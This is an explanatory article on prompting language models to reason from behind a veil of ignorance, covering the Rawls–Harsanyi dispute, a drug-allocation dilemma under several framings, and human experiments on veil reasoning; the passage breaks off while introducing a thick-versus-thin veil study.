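# Prompting language models to reason from behind a veil of ignorance

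## What a veil-of-ignorance prompt asks a language model to do

A veil-of-ignorance prompt tells a language model to judge a dilemma or divide a resource as if it did not know which of the affected people it would be. The idea comes from political philosophy, where the veil of ignorance removes the knowledge that would let people favour themselves when choosing. Psychologists have tested it on people for some years, but there are few direct tests on language models, and most date from 2025 and 2026. When a model answers differently with the instruction than without it, the change may come from impartial reasoning or merely from the wording of the instruction, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

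### The veil and the spectator

The philosopher John Rawls gave the veil its name. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people who must agree on the basic principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or religious convictions. They keep their general knowledge of economics, psychology and the other sciences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, and they try to do as well as they can for themselves. Since any of them could end up in any position, each has a reason to care about all the positions, but Rawls gives them no probabilities for where they will end up. The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same idea in papers of 1953 and 1955, but with equal probabilities. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) describes this version, the equal-chance veil, in which a person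 compares two social systems on the assumption that, in a society of *n* individuals, he has the same probability, 1/*n*, of taking the place of each.

Two centuries earlier, Adam Smith proposed judging ourselves by the standard of an impartial spectator, an informed onlooker with no stake in the outcome. The spectator's impartiality does not depend on ignorance, as it does behind the veil. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) describes consulting the spectator as checking that we have understood what others feel and that neither ignorance nor self-interest has distorted our view. People form the spectator from the attitudes of their society, so it can share that society's biases, and critics add that Smith left no clear procedure for questioning it. Tomczak suggests that an AI system might supplement the spectator, having learned from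 a wider range of circumstances than one person meets in a lifetime. The proposal is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, and Tomczak concedes that a system with no knowledge from outside our society could amplify the faults it was supposed to correct.

### Prompts, samples and written reasoning

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A developer can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. A veil instruction can go in the system prompt or in the user's message, and the choice may matter. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), which looked for stable moral principles in models' choices, warns that models are highly sensitive to context, phrasing and system instructions.

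The program produces an answer by sampling, which means it picks the next piece of text at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors the likelier pieces. Near zero, it almost always picks the likeliest, and at higher values it picks the others more often. Temperature can have a large effect on a measured verdict even when the question stays the same. If a model answering in one word at temperature 1 picks "five" over "one" at odds of 3 to 1, or in 75% of runs, halving the temperature squares the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A model's verdict is therefore better treated as a rate over many runs than as a single reply. A verdict shift, the difference between a model's answers to the same case with and without the veil prompt, means little unless the settings stay the same.

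Many experiments have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) formalizes this for trolley problems, in which someone must decide whom to save from an accident. Each vignette contains a description and two choices, and the model writes its reasoning after the vignette and before its decision. Researchers can get such reasoning by telling an ordinary model to "think step-by-step", or by using a reasoning model, which has learned to deliberate at length through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful outputs. Either way, the reasoning becomes part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can change the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

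A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a moral dilemma, it might write more exam questions instead of an answer. Post-training then makes the model follow instructions and favor certain kinds of answer. Both stages can shape a moral verdict. The 2024 study suggests that the similarity it found between different models may reflect norms in the training text. A large body of text will also include much writing about Rawls.

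### One case under five instructions

A single case can carry the comparison between instructions. It comes from Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, who took it from the philosopher Philippa Foot, author of *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). As a prompt it might read:

> A doctor has a supply of a life-saving drug. Six patients will die without it. One of them needs the whole supply. Each of the other five needs only a fifth. What should the doctor do?

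Giving the drug to the five is the greater-good choice, the option that saves more people. Many readers find it obvious, but Taurek argued that the numbers should not count in themselves. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, notes that those who side with Taurek have typically favoured tossing a coin, which gives each person an equal chance of survival. An experimenter who allows only the replies "one" and "five" excludes the coin toss.

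The same case can go to a model bare or with any of four instructions attached.

| Instruction | Words added to the case | Where the chooser stands | What the chooser lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No framing | None | Unspecified | Nothing |
| Equal-chance veil | "You will be one of these six patients, with the same chance of being each." | Among the patients | Knowledge of which patient |
| Rawlsian veil | "You will be one of these six patients. You do not know which, and you have no basis for assigning probabilities." | Among the patients | Knowledge of which patient, and the odds |
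| Impartial spectator | "Judge as an informed onlooker with nothing to gain or lose." | Outside the group | A stake in the outcome |
| Instructed ignorance | "Ignore who these people are." | Unspecified | Facts about the patients |

Under the equal-chance veil, the chooser's own life depends on the decision, and the odds are explicit. An experimenter can state them person by person, as in the table, or group by group, as a one in six chance of being the patient who needs everything and a five in six chance of being one of the others. The two forms are equivalent, but the grouped form puts the larger number next to the larger group. Marketplace (2020) reported on a charity experiment that used the grouped form, in which human participants learned that they had a one in three chance of being an American who benefited from a donation and a two in three chance of being an Indian who did.

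Harsanyi also allowed that the equal chance might be read in two ways. It might apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence separates them, or it might express a purely moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. On the moral reading, the instruction already contains a good part of a moral theory, and a model that follows it starts from that part rather than deriving it.

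Rawls declined to assign probabilities, writing in a passage reproduced in a Pomona College handout that there seem to be "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of turning out to be anybody. Harsanyi replied that nobody who has to choose can do without probabilities. If someone can choose freely between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, taking the first implies that he thinks the chance of a win is at least one half, even if he claims to have no view. By the same reasoning, a chooser who follows maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst-off person does best, acts as if he were almost certain to be that person. Even someone who rejects this objection to Rawls can see the practical difficulty for an experiment. The drug case lists six patients, so a model may assume it has a one-in-six chance of being each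 of them. If it does so despite an instruction not to, its final answer will not show it.

The Rawlsian wording also departs from Rawls in a way that experiments can seldom avoid. His veil is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "thick". It hides the chooser's identity, the particular facts about everyone else, and the facts about the society and its history. A "thin" veil, such as Harsanyi's, hides only who the chooser is. A prompt that states how many patients there are and how much each one needs is therefore thin, even with the probabilities removed. Rawls's parties also chose principles for the main institutions of a society rather than deciding who gets a drug. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* is closer to his purpose because it has people select principles to govern AI from behind the veil. A veil prompt has the model choose instead, usually in a single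 case.

Some veils hide much less. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues hid only age, asking people to pick a policy for allocating ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic as if they did not know their own age group.

The spectator instruction takes the chooser out of the group. The chooser has no personal risk to weigh, so the answer has to come from concern for the patients. The instruction leaves open how the spectator should judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia groups the spectators of Hume and Smith with Harsanyi's chooser, as observers who know everyone's desires and seek to satisfy them as far as possible overall. Tomczak, by contrast, stresses that Smith cared more about motives and the propriety of an action than about its results. A model trained on both accounts could follow either and still comply with the instruction.

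"Ignore who these people are" tells a model to disregard facts about the patients. The bare drug case gives no such facts, but in Taurek's own variation, the patient who needs the whole supply is David, whom the holder of the drug knows and likes. Harsanyi gives an example with a different kind of fact. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The instruction doesn't distinguish between the friendship and the cancer. An impartial judge might want to set aside the friendship, but many people would want to consider the cancer because it affects how much good the drug would do.

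Hiding a fact is also different from telling someone to disregard it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) gives the example of orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so the jury can't see them. A prompt that mentions David's friendship and then tells the model to ignore it relies on instructed ignorance, because the information is still in the text from which the model computes its answer. Even removing the information can fail if other details carry it. The paper describes a medical algorithm that did not receive patients' race but used past health-care costs as a measure of need. Because less money had gone to Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than white patients with comparable conditions.

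### One veiled question or two stages

An experimenter can use a veil of ignorance in two ways. In the simpler design, the model answers once with the veil instruction, and the experimenter compares that answer with the one it gives to the same case without the instruction. In the two-stage design, the model first answers from behind the veil and then judges the ordinary case, and the experimenter uses the second judgement as the result. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used two stages with human participants, who then made more greater-good choices than people who had not done the veil stage.

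The single-question and two-stage designs measure different things. A single veiled question can turn a moral problem into one of self-interest by asking what a person would want if they had five chances in six of needing only a fifth of the drug. A model that replies "save the five" may have answered that question correctly without changing its view of what the doctor ought to do. The two-stage procedure tests whether that view changes, so it is more demanding.

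The two-stage design does not transfer neatly from people to models. A person remembers the first stage, but a model can use it only if the earlier exchange is still in its prompt. In that case, the model may simply be keeping its second answer consistent with the earlier text. In a fresh conversation, nothing normally carries over, so there is no effect to find. A useful comparison would keep the conversation going but replace the veil with another first question of similar length and subject.

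The drug case is also more useful for explaining these designs than for running them. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing, the overwhelming majority of respondents chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than to one, without being asked to reason from behind a veil. If models answer the same way, adding a veil could hardly increase how often they make the greater-good choice, so an experimenter would need a dilemma that splits their answers without the veil.

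A veil of ignorance may shift a model's verdict on such a dilemma, as it does people's, but the model's own explanation is weak evidence of why. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared 13 models on six dilemmas with three types of prompt and found nearly identical patterns of moral justification throughout. Some models gave justifications typical of advanced moral development for choices typical of an earlier stage. A model that mentions fairness to all six patients might have reasoned from behind the veil to choosing the five, or it might have recognised the kind of answer that usually follows such an instruction.

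## What each version of the veil recommends

To judge whether a model has used the veil correctly, an experimenter must first work out what a chooser behind that veil should pick. Behind the equal-chance veil, the chooser in the drug case is equally likely to be any of the six patients. His chance of survival is 5/6 if the doctor saves the five and 1/6 if the doctor saves the one. If the doctor tosses a coin to decide, it is 1/2 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/2. A chooser who simply wants to live will therefore tell the doctor to save the five.

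That advice depends on the odds. Suppose a prompt gives him a 90% chance of being the patient who needs the whole supply and a 2% chance of being each of the others. Saving the one gives him a 90% chance of survival and saving the five only 10%, so self-interest favours the one. An impartial spectator has no reason to change her mind, because the six patients and their needs are the same as before, so unequal odds make a useful experimental control. Even equal odds can cause problems. If a prompt uses the fair-sounding wording "You are equally likely to be the patient who needs everything or one of the other five", the chooser's chance of survival is 1/2 whatever the doctor does, and self-interest favours neither option.

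### From equal chances to average utility

Harsanyi's argument extends this reasoning from survival to everything people care about, and it needs three premises. The chooser has an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being each of the *n* people in a society. He maximizes expected utility, meaning that he multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the largest sum. He can also compare utilities across people, placing life as the richest person and life as the poorest on a single scale. If *u*₁ is the utility of one member of the society, *u*₂ that of another, and so on, the expected utility of ending up somewhere in that society is

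(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ

This is the average utility of its members. A self-interested chooser behind the veil therefore prefers the society with the higher average. If both societies have the same number of people, that society also has the higher total utility, so he makes the same choice a utilitarian would.

Rawls objected to assuming an equal chance of being each person. As Gustafsson (2018) explains in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Rawls lets the parties use probabilities that rest on facts, such as the risks people will run in a given society. They may not infer equal chances from a mere lack of evidence, because they would then be estimating what the veil is meant to hide. Rawls also thought that a choice by maximin would be easier to justify to one's descendants. Harsanyi thought it would be harder, because any descendant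 who was not the worst-off person in society could complain that his ancestor had voted to give someone else undue priority, denying him a life-saving drug or an education.

Philosophers still dispute this premise. Lara Buchak has defended a form of utilitarianism that starts from a version of Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption but gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Weithman (2024), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, replies that her equal-chance assumption is untenable for Rawls's question of how a society should distribute its goods.

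Harsanyi defended expected utility by pointing to its postulates, which are hard to reject one at a time. For instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and a more valuable prize is better than a less valuable one at the same odds. Rawls objected that economists estimate utilities from choices between gambles, so the utilities seem to reflect a person's taste for gambling, which he thought had no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these choices show how much things matter to a person. A man who pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000 is making a bad bet in money terms, and Harsanyi's explanation is that he needs the large sum badly and cares little about losing the small one. This is persuasive if the man does need the money, but less so if he buys tickets because he enjoys the draw, and we can't tell which from the purchase alone.

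Rawls also doubted that anyone can compare utilities across people. Harsanyi replied that we do it constantly, whenever we decide which friend would get more from a present. The chooser has to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If I am judging whether a dormitory's fish-heavy menu is fair, I have to consider how much the students like fish, not how much I do. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were meaningful in principle because the same psychological laws govern everyone, so I would presumably have your preferences if I had your biology and history. He conceded that the comparisons are often wrong in practice.

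Another objection is that this chooser takes people's desires as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racial prejudice in a segregated society. Harsanyi's thin veil lets prejudiced preferences count alongside everyone else's, while Rawls's thick veil hides them because he wanted principles that could be used to criticize existing desires. This problem largely doesn't arise in the drug case, since all six patients want to live, but it might in a dilemma about housing or policing.

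### Choosing by the worst outcome

Under maximin, the chooser decides as if an enemy were going to assign his place in society, as Rawls put it. Rawls thought this was a poor way to make most decisions, but rational when three conditions hold: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the option maximin selects guarantees a result he can accept and cares relatively little about improving, and the alternatives have possible outcomes he could not accept. Rawls later gave the missing probabilities a minor role and relied mainly on one option having an acceptable worst outcome when the others did not.

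Rawls believed that the choice of a society's basic principles meets these conditions. The parties choose once, cannot renegotiate, and the result shapes everything they can do afterwards. Under his principles, even the worst-placed citizen keeps equal basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum, while a principle of maximizing utility guarantees none of them. Rawls thought that someone who would risk the freedom to practise their religion for a chance of higher income does not understand what it is to have religious convictions. He denied that this reasoning assumes the parties are naturally timid, since people who enjoy risk also buy health insurance.

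Rawls also had an argument that does not depend on a decision rule. The parties must choose principles they could willingly keep to wherever they end up. He thought few people could sincerely accept worse life prospects merely so that others who were already better off could gain more, and that someone who agreed to such terms hoping to land near the top would be agreeing in bad faith.

Harsanyi argued against maximin with a choice between two jobs. One is tedious and badly paid, in New York, where you live. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago and you would have to fly there. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the New York job however safe the plane and however good the offer. Rawls could agree that this is absurd, because he didn't recommend maximin for ordinary decisions. He claimed that it is reasonable for the exceptional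 choice made behind the veil.

Harsanyi's example of the two pneumonia patients is harder to dismiss because it concerns distribution. A rule that favours the worst-off gives the antibiotic to the patient with terminal cancer, and the otherwise healthy patient dies. He made the same argument about education. If there were resources for only one person, the rule would fund training that might teach a severely disabled person to tie his shoelaces before it funded advanced mathematics for someone with exceptional talent. He thought Rawls's theory and utilitarianism agree in most situations, so only cases like these can show which is better. Such cases are also useful to experimenters, because a dilemma on which both rules agree cannot show which one a model is following.

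These examples target the difference principle, Rawls's rule that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Gustafsson distinguishes it from maximin as a rule for an individual facing uncertainty. A person could accept either without the other, and Rawls used maximin mainly to support basic liberties and a guaranteed minimum. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) examines Rawls's later defence of the difference principle, which rests on reciprocity and takes an equal division of income and wealth as its benchmark.

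Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even without any probabilities about who they are. In the example, one arrangement is a gamble with two equally likely results: Alice gets a well-being of 5 and Bob gets 1, or the reverse. The other arrangement gives each of them 2 for certain. Applied to final outcomes, the difference principle selects the certain 2, because somebody always ends up with 1 under the gamble. But the gamble gives Alice and Bob each an expected well-being of 3, so the chooser would prefer it whether they turned out to be Alice or Bob. An egalitarian might object that we know in advance we would regret the unequal result. Gustafsson replies that Rawls's parties are looking after their own interests and have no prior commitment to equality. The example does not count against the version of the principle Rawls favoured, which compares people's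 expectations and would choose the gamble.

The same ambiguity means that maximin gives no single answer in the drug case. If the chooser applies it to final outcomes, the options tie, because the worst-off patient dies either way. A lexical version breaks the tie by comparing the next worst-off person, and then the next. *Original position arguments* notes that the philosophers Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs both thought Rawls's reasoning better supports this version. The lexical rule favors saving the five, because after one dead patient is set aside under each option, the remaining five all live if the doctor saves the five, whereas four of them die if he saves the one. But if the chooser applies maximin to each patient's chance of survival, it favors the coin toss, which gives everyone a 1/2 chance, while saving the five leaves one patient with no chance.

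The drug case also fails to meet Rawls's conditions. No option guarantees every patient a tolerable result, so a cautious chooser cannot secure an acceptable minimum. An experimenter who gives a model the Rawlsian veil and marks "save the five" as the correct answer is relying on reasoning that Rawls did not supply.

### Four ways to divide income

The disagreement is easier to measure in money. Suppose a chooser will join one of four societies, with an equal chance of receiving its high or low income. Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year.

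| Society | High income | Low income | Expected income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 42.5 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 40 |

A chooser who maximizes expected income picks A. A chooser who follows maximin picks D, because its lowest income, 40, is higher than the lowest income in any other option. But Harsanyi's rule is to maximize expected *utility*, and an extra $10,000 usually means more to someone on $10,000 than to someone on $90,000. A chooser who follows his rule picks A only if extra money loses value slowly as income rises.

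Economists often describe the alternative with constant relative risk aversion, where the utility of an income *c* is *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and the coefficient γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra money loses its value. When γ is 1, utility becomes the logarithm of *c*, and doubling an income adds the same utility whatever the starting point. When γ is 0, every dollar adds the same utility, so the chooser maximizes expected income.

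The results are easiest to read as certainty equivalents. A society's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed income that the chooser would find as good as the gamble of living in that society. At a coefficient of 1, it is the square root of the product of the two incomes, which for society B is √(60 × 30), or about 42.4. For any other coefficient γ, it is [(*h*^(1−γ) + *l*^(1−γ))/2]^(1/(1−γ)), where *h* is the high income and *l* the low one.

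| Society | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 31.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| B | 42.4 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| C | 41.8 | 41.2 | 39.97 |
| D | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

At a coefficient of 1 the chooser picks B, and at 2 he picks C. At 4 he narrowly picks D, because the gamble in C is worth about $31 a year less to him than D's certain $40,000. As the coefficient rises further, the certainty equivalents approach the lowest income in each society, and the ranking approaches maximin's. Choosing any of the four societies is therefore consistent with equal chances and expected utility. A chooser who picks D might be following Rawls, or might be following Harsanyi and strongly dislike risk.

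He might also not dislike risk, but have read the odds differently. If only one person in ten receives the high income and the chooser weights his chances accordingly, the expected incomes are 19 in A, 33 in B, 36.5 in C and 40 in D, so he would now pick D based on expected income alone. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, stresses that not knowing who one will be does not by itself give priority to the worst-off, and proposes testing models separately under equal and population-weighted probabilities.

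A concern for fairness can lead to the same choices. An impartial spectator, who will receive none of these incomes and so faces no risk, might judge that a gain matters more when it goes to someone poorer. If she applies the same curve to the two groups, she gets the same certainty equivalents and the same ranking. Choosing B behind the veil could therefore reflect caution, a view about how money benefits people, or a view about what the rich owe the poor.

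In the first study of *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants chose a principle for an AI assistant without knowing whether they would have a good or bad position in a tree-harvesting game. Their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in their choices, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2%. This suggests that their choices reflected more than their willingness to take risks. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off has an obvious reason to mention fairness.

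Choosing a decision rule for the veil is partly a moral decision. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals rather than a technical point in decision theory. Rawls withheld probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between separate people, whereas Harsanyi's equal chances of being anyone express an ideal of impersonality in which everyone's utility is added into one sum.

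### Whether the veil applies to a single dilemma

In a 1974 paper, which Harsanyi quotes in a postscript, Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and was never meant to govern how a doctor should treat his patients. On this view, it is a mistake to put a single medical dilemma, such as the case of the pneumonia patients, behind a Rawlsian veil.

Harsanyi called this "a singularly inept defense". The doctor's choice between two patients becomes a national policy question when a country must decide whether scarce medical staff and resources should go first to those who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. That decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people moral principles change, if they do change with scale, and what makes that number special.

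The enlarged example shows that the pneumonia case cannot be dismissed for being small, but Rawls's reasons for treating the basic structure separately do not all depend on how many people are affected. People cannot easily leave their society's main institutions, which shape their life prospects, and the parties have to be able to support those institutions willingly. A decision about one dose of a drug is just as final for the patients, but it does not set the terms on which they live together. Someone who accepts this can still use a veil for single cases, as long as they attribute it to Harsanyi. He meant his model to evaluate social practices as well as whole societies, and it requires only that the judge seriously try to disregard their own position.

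People can also use the veil to choose rules that are narrower than a constitution but cover more than one patient. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* works with general principles because the public can examine and debate a principle more easily than many individual verdicts. A hospital could do the same with the drug, choosing a rule for all future shortages before anyone knows who will fall ill. The study's results show that a veil can influence choices outside the setting Rawls intended, but the paper acknowledges that experiments cannot settle the moral question of whether it is the right procedure there.

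### Impartiality and harming one to save more

In the drug case, the doctor who saves the five withholds a drug from the sixth patient but does not use that patient for anything. Harsanyi relied on this difference when Rawls suggested that favouring whoever benefits most treats the loser merely as a means. He replied that treating someone merely as a means, in the ordinary sense, involves using their body or abilities to serve others, and that denying them a resource they had no prior claim to does not count.

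In a variant of the case, the five need organs, and the doctor can save them only by killing the sixth patient and taking his. A chooser with an equal chance of being each patient still survives with probability 5/6 if the doctor goes ahead and 1/6 if he refuses. If only survival counts, the equal-chance veil recommends the killing as firmly as it recommended giving the drug to the five. A fuller calculation might not, because patients would fear hospitals that did this, and Harsanyi's chooser would have to count that fear.

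A doctor can refuse to kill the sixth patient without being partial. If he would refuse whoever the six people were, even if his own child were among the five, he is applying the same rule about what one may do to a person to everyone. Taurek's coin toss is also impartial. Conversely, a doctor who saves the five because one of them is his friend is being partial, even though he chooses the greater good.

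A veil prompt that makes a model more willing to sacrifice one person for five may therefore not have made it more impartial. It may have weakened the model's objection to killing, or turned the question into one about survival odds. Many of the dilemmas researchers use involve both weighing numbers of people and deciding whether to inflict a harm such as killing, so a rise in greater-good choices could come from a change in how the model treats either one.

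## What veil reasoning does to human judgement

Experiments show how much reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance can change people's judgements, which gives some idea of what to look for in a model. In 2019, Huang and colleagues reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants. They preregistered four of them, filing their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

### From the footbridge to the self-driving car

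In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Relatively few people approve of pushing him. In the first stage of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the veil group imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people, so the odds of living were the same as in the drug case. They said what they would want for themselves, and then gave their moral judgement of the ordinary dilemma. The control group read only the ordinary dilemma. The veil group approved of pushing in the ordinary dilemma more often than the control group did.

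The other cases followed the same pattern. The careers website Ladders describes a medical case in which participants decided whether to take one patient off oxygen to benefit nine others. Those who had done the veil exercise chose to do so more often and thought it more moral. The charity case involved a real donation of $200. Marketplace's *Want to be fair* (2020) reports that the exercise made people more likely to give the money to a charity that helped Indian patients rather than to one that would cure a single American of blindness.

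The last case involved a self-driving car that must either hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. People tend to agree that such a car should protect the greatest number, but they would rather buy one that protects them as passengers. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) attributes this finding to a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues. After the veil exercise, participants were more supportive of a car that would save the nine.

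The veil moved people towards the greater good in all four cases, but it can't have corrected the same fault in each. A donor may favour someone from his own country, and a person who pictures himself in the car has reason to want it to protect him. Someone judging the footbridge case has no such stake and knows nothing about the six people that would make him prefer one to another. If the veil makes him more willing to push, it may have weakened his objection to killing, as in the organ case, rather than made him more impartial.

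Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. But an opponent of pushing could accept all the results and conclude that the exercise had made people's judgement worse.

### What the control conditions exclude

Besides adopting a veil, the veil group in a two-stage experiment goes over the numbers an extra time, works out the odds, imagines being the people affected, and commits to one answer before giving the one that counts. Any of these extra steps could change a judgement. In *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) describe trolley experiments without a veil, in which people who read the full consequences of each action were more likely to save the five. People decided fastest when they had this information and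 chose to save the five. But the Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* reports that people stayed reluctant to kill at close quarters no matter how the experimenters presented the problem. The odds that they would save the five were five times greater when they could do it with a switch.

To isolate the effect of impartiality, Huang and colleagues also gave one control group a perspective-taking exercise in their fifth experiment of 2019, a preregistered study with 735 participants. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the car's passenger and a nine in ten chance of being one of the nine pedestrians. The control group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups then judged the ordinary case, and the veil group gave more utilitarian responses.

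Both groups had to handle probabilities, compare one life with nine and picture themselves in either position, so those activities alone can't explain the gap. But the groups were also likely to give different first answers. A self-interested person in the veil group would want the car to swerve, while one in the control group would want it to stay on course. If people then tried to be consistent, the two groups would judge the ordinary case differently even if nobody had thought about impartiality. The reversed exercise may also have made the control group less utilitarian than it would have been with no exercise, which would widen the gap even if the veil had no effect.

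Huang and colleagues state that anchoring, the pull of an earlier number or answer on a later one, cannot explain their effects, but the reversed-odds experiment alone can't establish this. A better control would lead people to the same first answer without giving them equal chances, for example by telling them they have a 99% chance of being one particular pedestrian, so that they want the car to swerve for purely selfish reasons. If the veil group still gave more utilitarian judgements of the ordinary case than this group, consistency with the first answer could not be the reason. By 2021, Huang and colleagues accepted that probability calculation, numerical thinking and perspective-taking might contribute to the effect, and ruled them out only as complete explanations.

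Martin and colleagues object to the odds participants are given. As Bruno and colleagues summarise the criticism, a participant with a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian gains by saving the pedestrians, so the exercise encourages selfishness. Harsanyi would not have seen this as a fault, because his chooser is self-interested by design.

Martin and colleagues propose an alternative in which participants have even odds of being the passenger or one of the pedestrians. They found that these participants favoured the utilitarian outcome more than people who saw the case only as the passenger, and that their moral judgements agreed better with their willingness to buy a utilitarian car. As in the drug case, even odds remove any selfish reason to prefer either outcome, but they no longer treat everyone equally. With nine pedestrians, the participant would be nine times as likely to be the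 passenger as to be any particular pedestrian.

The comparison group imagined being the one person whom the utilitarian car would kill, so the result shows that people judge differently without that stake. It doesn't show that even odds of being each person involved make people more impartial than having no role in the accident.

### Ventilators and the participant's own age

People's sense of what is fair often favours their own side. Huang and colleagues cite a study of how China and the United States should share the cost of reducing climate change. Participants from both countries thought the United States should pay more than China, but Chinese participants put its share much further above half than Americans did. If a veil removes this bias, it should have the largest effect on the judgements of people who have something to lose.

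The ventilator study of 2021 tested this with a scenario in which a doctor has one ventilator left. Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old man for it, but a 25-year-old patient arrived moments after him. Whichever patient gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants read that some ethicists prefer "first come, first served" because it does not discriminate by age, and that a utilitarian principle favours saving the most years of life. They then judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor to give the ventilator to the younger patient. Before judging, the veil group imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient and said what they would want for themselves.

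The chooser is equally likely to be either patient, so his chance of getting the ventilator is 1/2 whatever the doctor does, and the objection to nine-in-ten odds does not apply. He can expect to gain 27.5 years if the younger patient gets the ventilator and 7.5 if the older one does. Maximin also favours the younger patient if it compares whole lives, because dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. A preference for the younger patient therefore cannot show whether someone reasoned like Harsanyi or like Rawls.

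In the first study, with 414 participants after exclusions, 65.8% of the veil group accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53.2% of the control group. Participants also rated how acceptable the choice was, and the difference between the groups' ratings fell just short of statistical significance. The team then repeated the study with 1,256 participants and found a smaller difference in acceptance, with 61.2% in the veil group and 53.0% in the control group. The odds of accepting the choice were 1.4 times as high in the veil group (an odds ratio of 1.40). This time, participants' ratings also differed clearly between the groups.

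The second study was large enough to break down by age. The last column of the table shows what the veil group said in the first stage they would want for themselves.

| Participant's age | Control group: acceptable to favour the younger patient | Veil group: acceptable to favour the younger patient | Veil group, first stage: would want the younger patient saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 18–30 | 65.8% | 61.8% | 82.9% |
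| 31–59 | 47.4% | 60.6% | 75.4% |
| 60 and over | 32.9% | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The whole shift came from people over 30. Approval among the youngest fell by about four points, well within the margin of error. If veil reasoning generally pushed people towards the greater good, it should have moved the youngest too, since about a third of them had room to change their minds.

The youngest group's results are also evidence against the idea that people merely repeat their first answer to be consistent. Behind the veil, 83% of this group wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 62% then judged that choice acceptable, no more than in the control group. If people were just being consistent, the veil should have had a large effect on this group.

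Huang and colleagues conclude that the veil eliminated self-serving bias among older participants. That is a reasonable reading, but age is only a rough measure of self-interest. Older people might value waiting one's turn more, or sympathise more readily with a patient of their own age. The figure for the oldest veil group also comes from only 37 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 76%.

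The comprehension checks removed far more people from the veil group than from the control group. In the second study, 405 of 897 veil participants (45%) failed at least one check, compared with 117 of 881 control participants (13%). The veil group had two dilemmas to understand rather than one. Excluding so many people could leave the veil group with unusually careful readers, but the effect hardly changes when everyone is included, at 60.9% against 52.6%. Among those aged 60 and over, including everyone lowers the veil group's figure from 62% to 55%, still well above the control group's 33%.

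The control group did no exercise in either study. The team wanted to know whether hospitals should use veil reasoning at all, so they measured its net effect rather than the contribution of each part. They also noted that the wording of their question might have influenced the answers. Asking whether one action is "morally acceptable" may encourage people to think about rules, whereas asking which of two actions is morally better may encourage them to compare outcomes.

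### Thick and thin veils for the same person

All these exercises use a thin veil, with the odds stated. Bruno and colleagues set out to compare it with a thicker one. Their participants chose between utilitarian, maximin and non-utilitarian behaviour for an autonomous vehicle in an accident. A third option is useful because a dilemma with only two choices can hide a preference for maximin.

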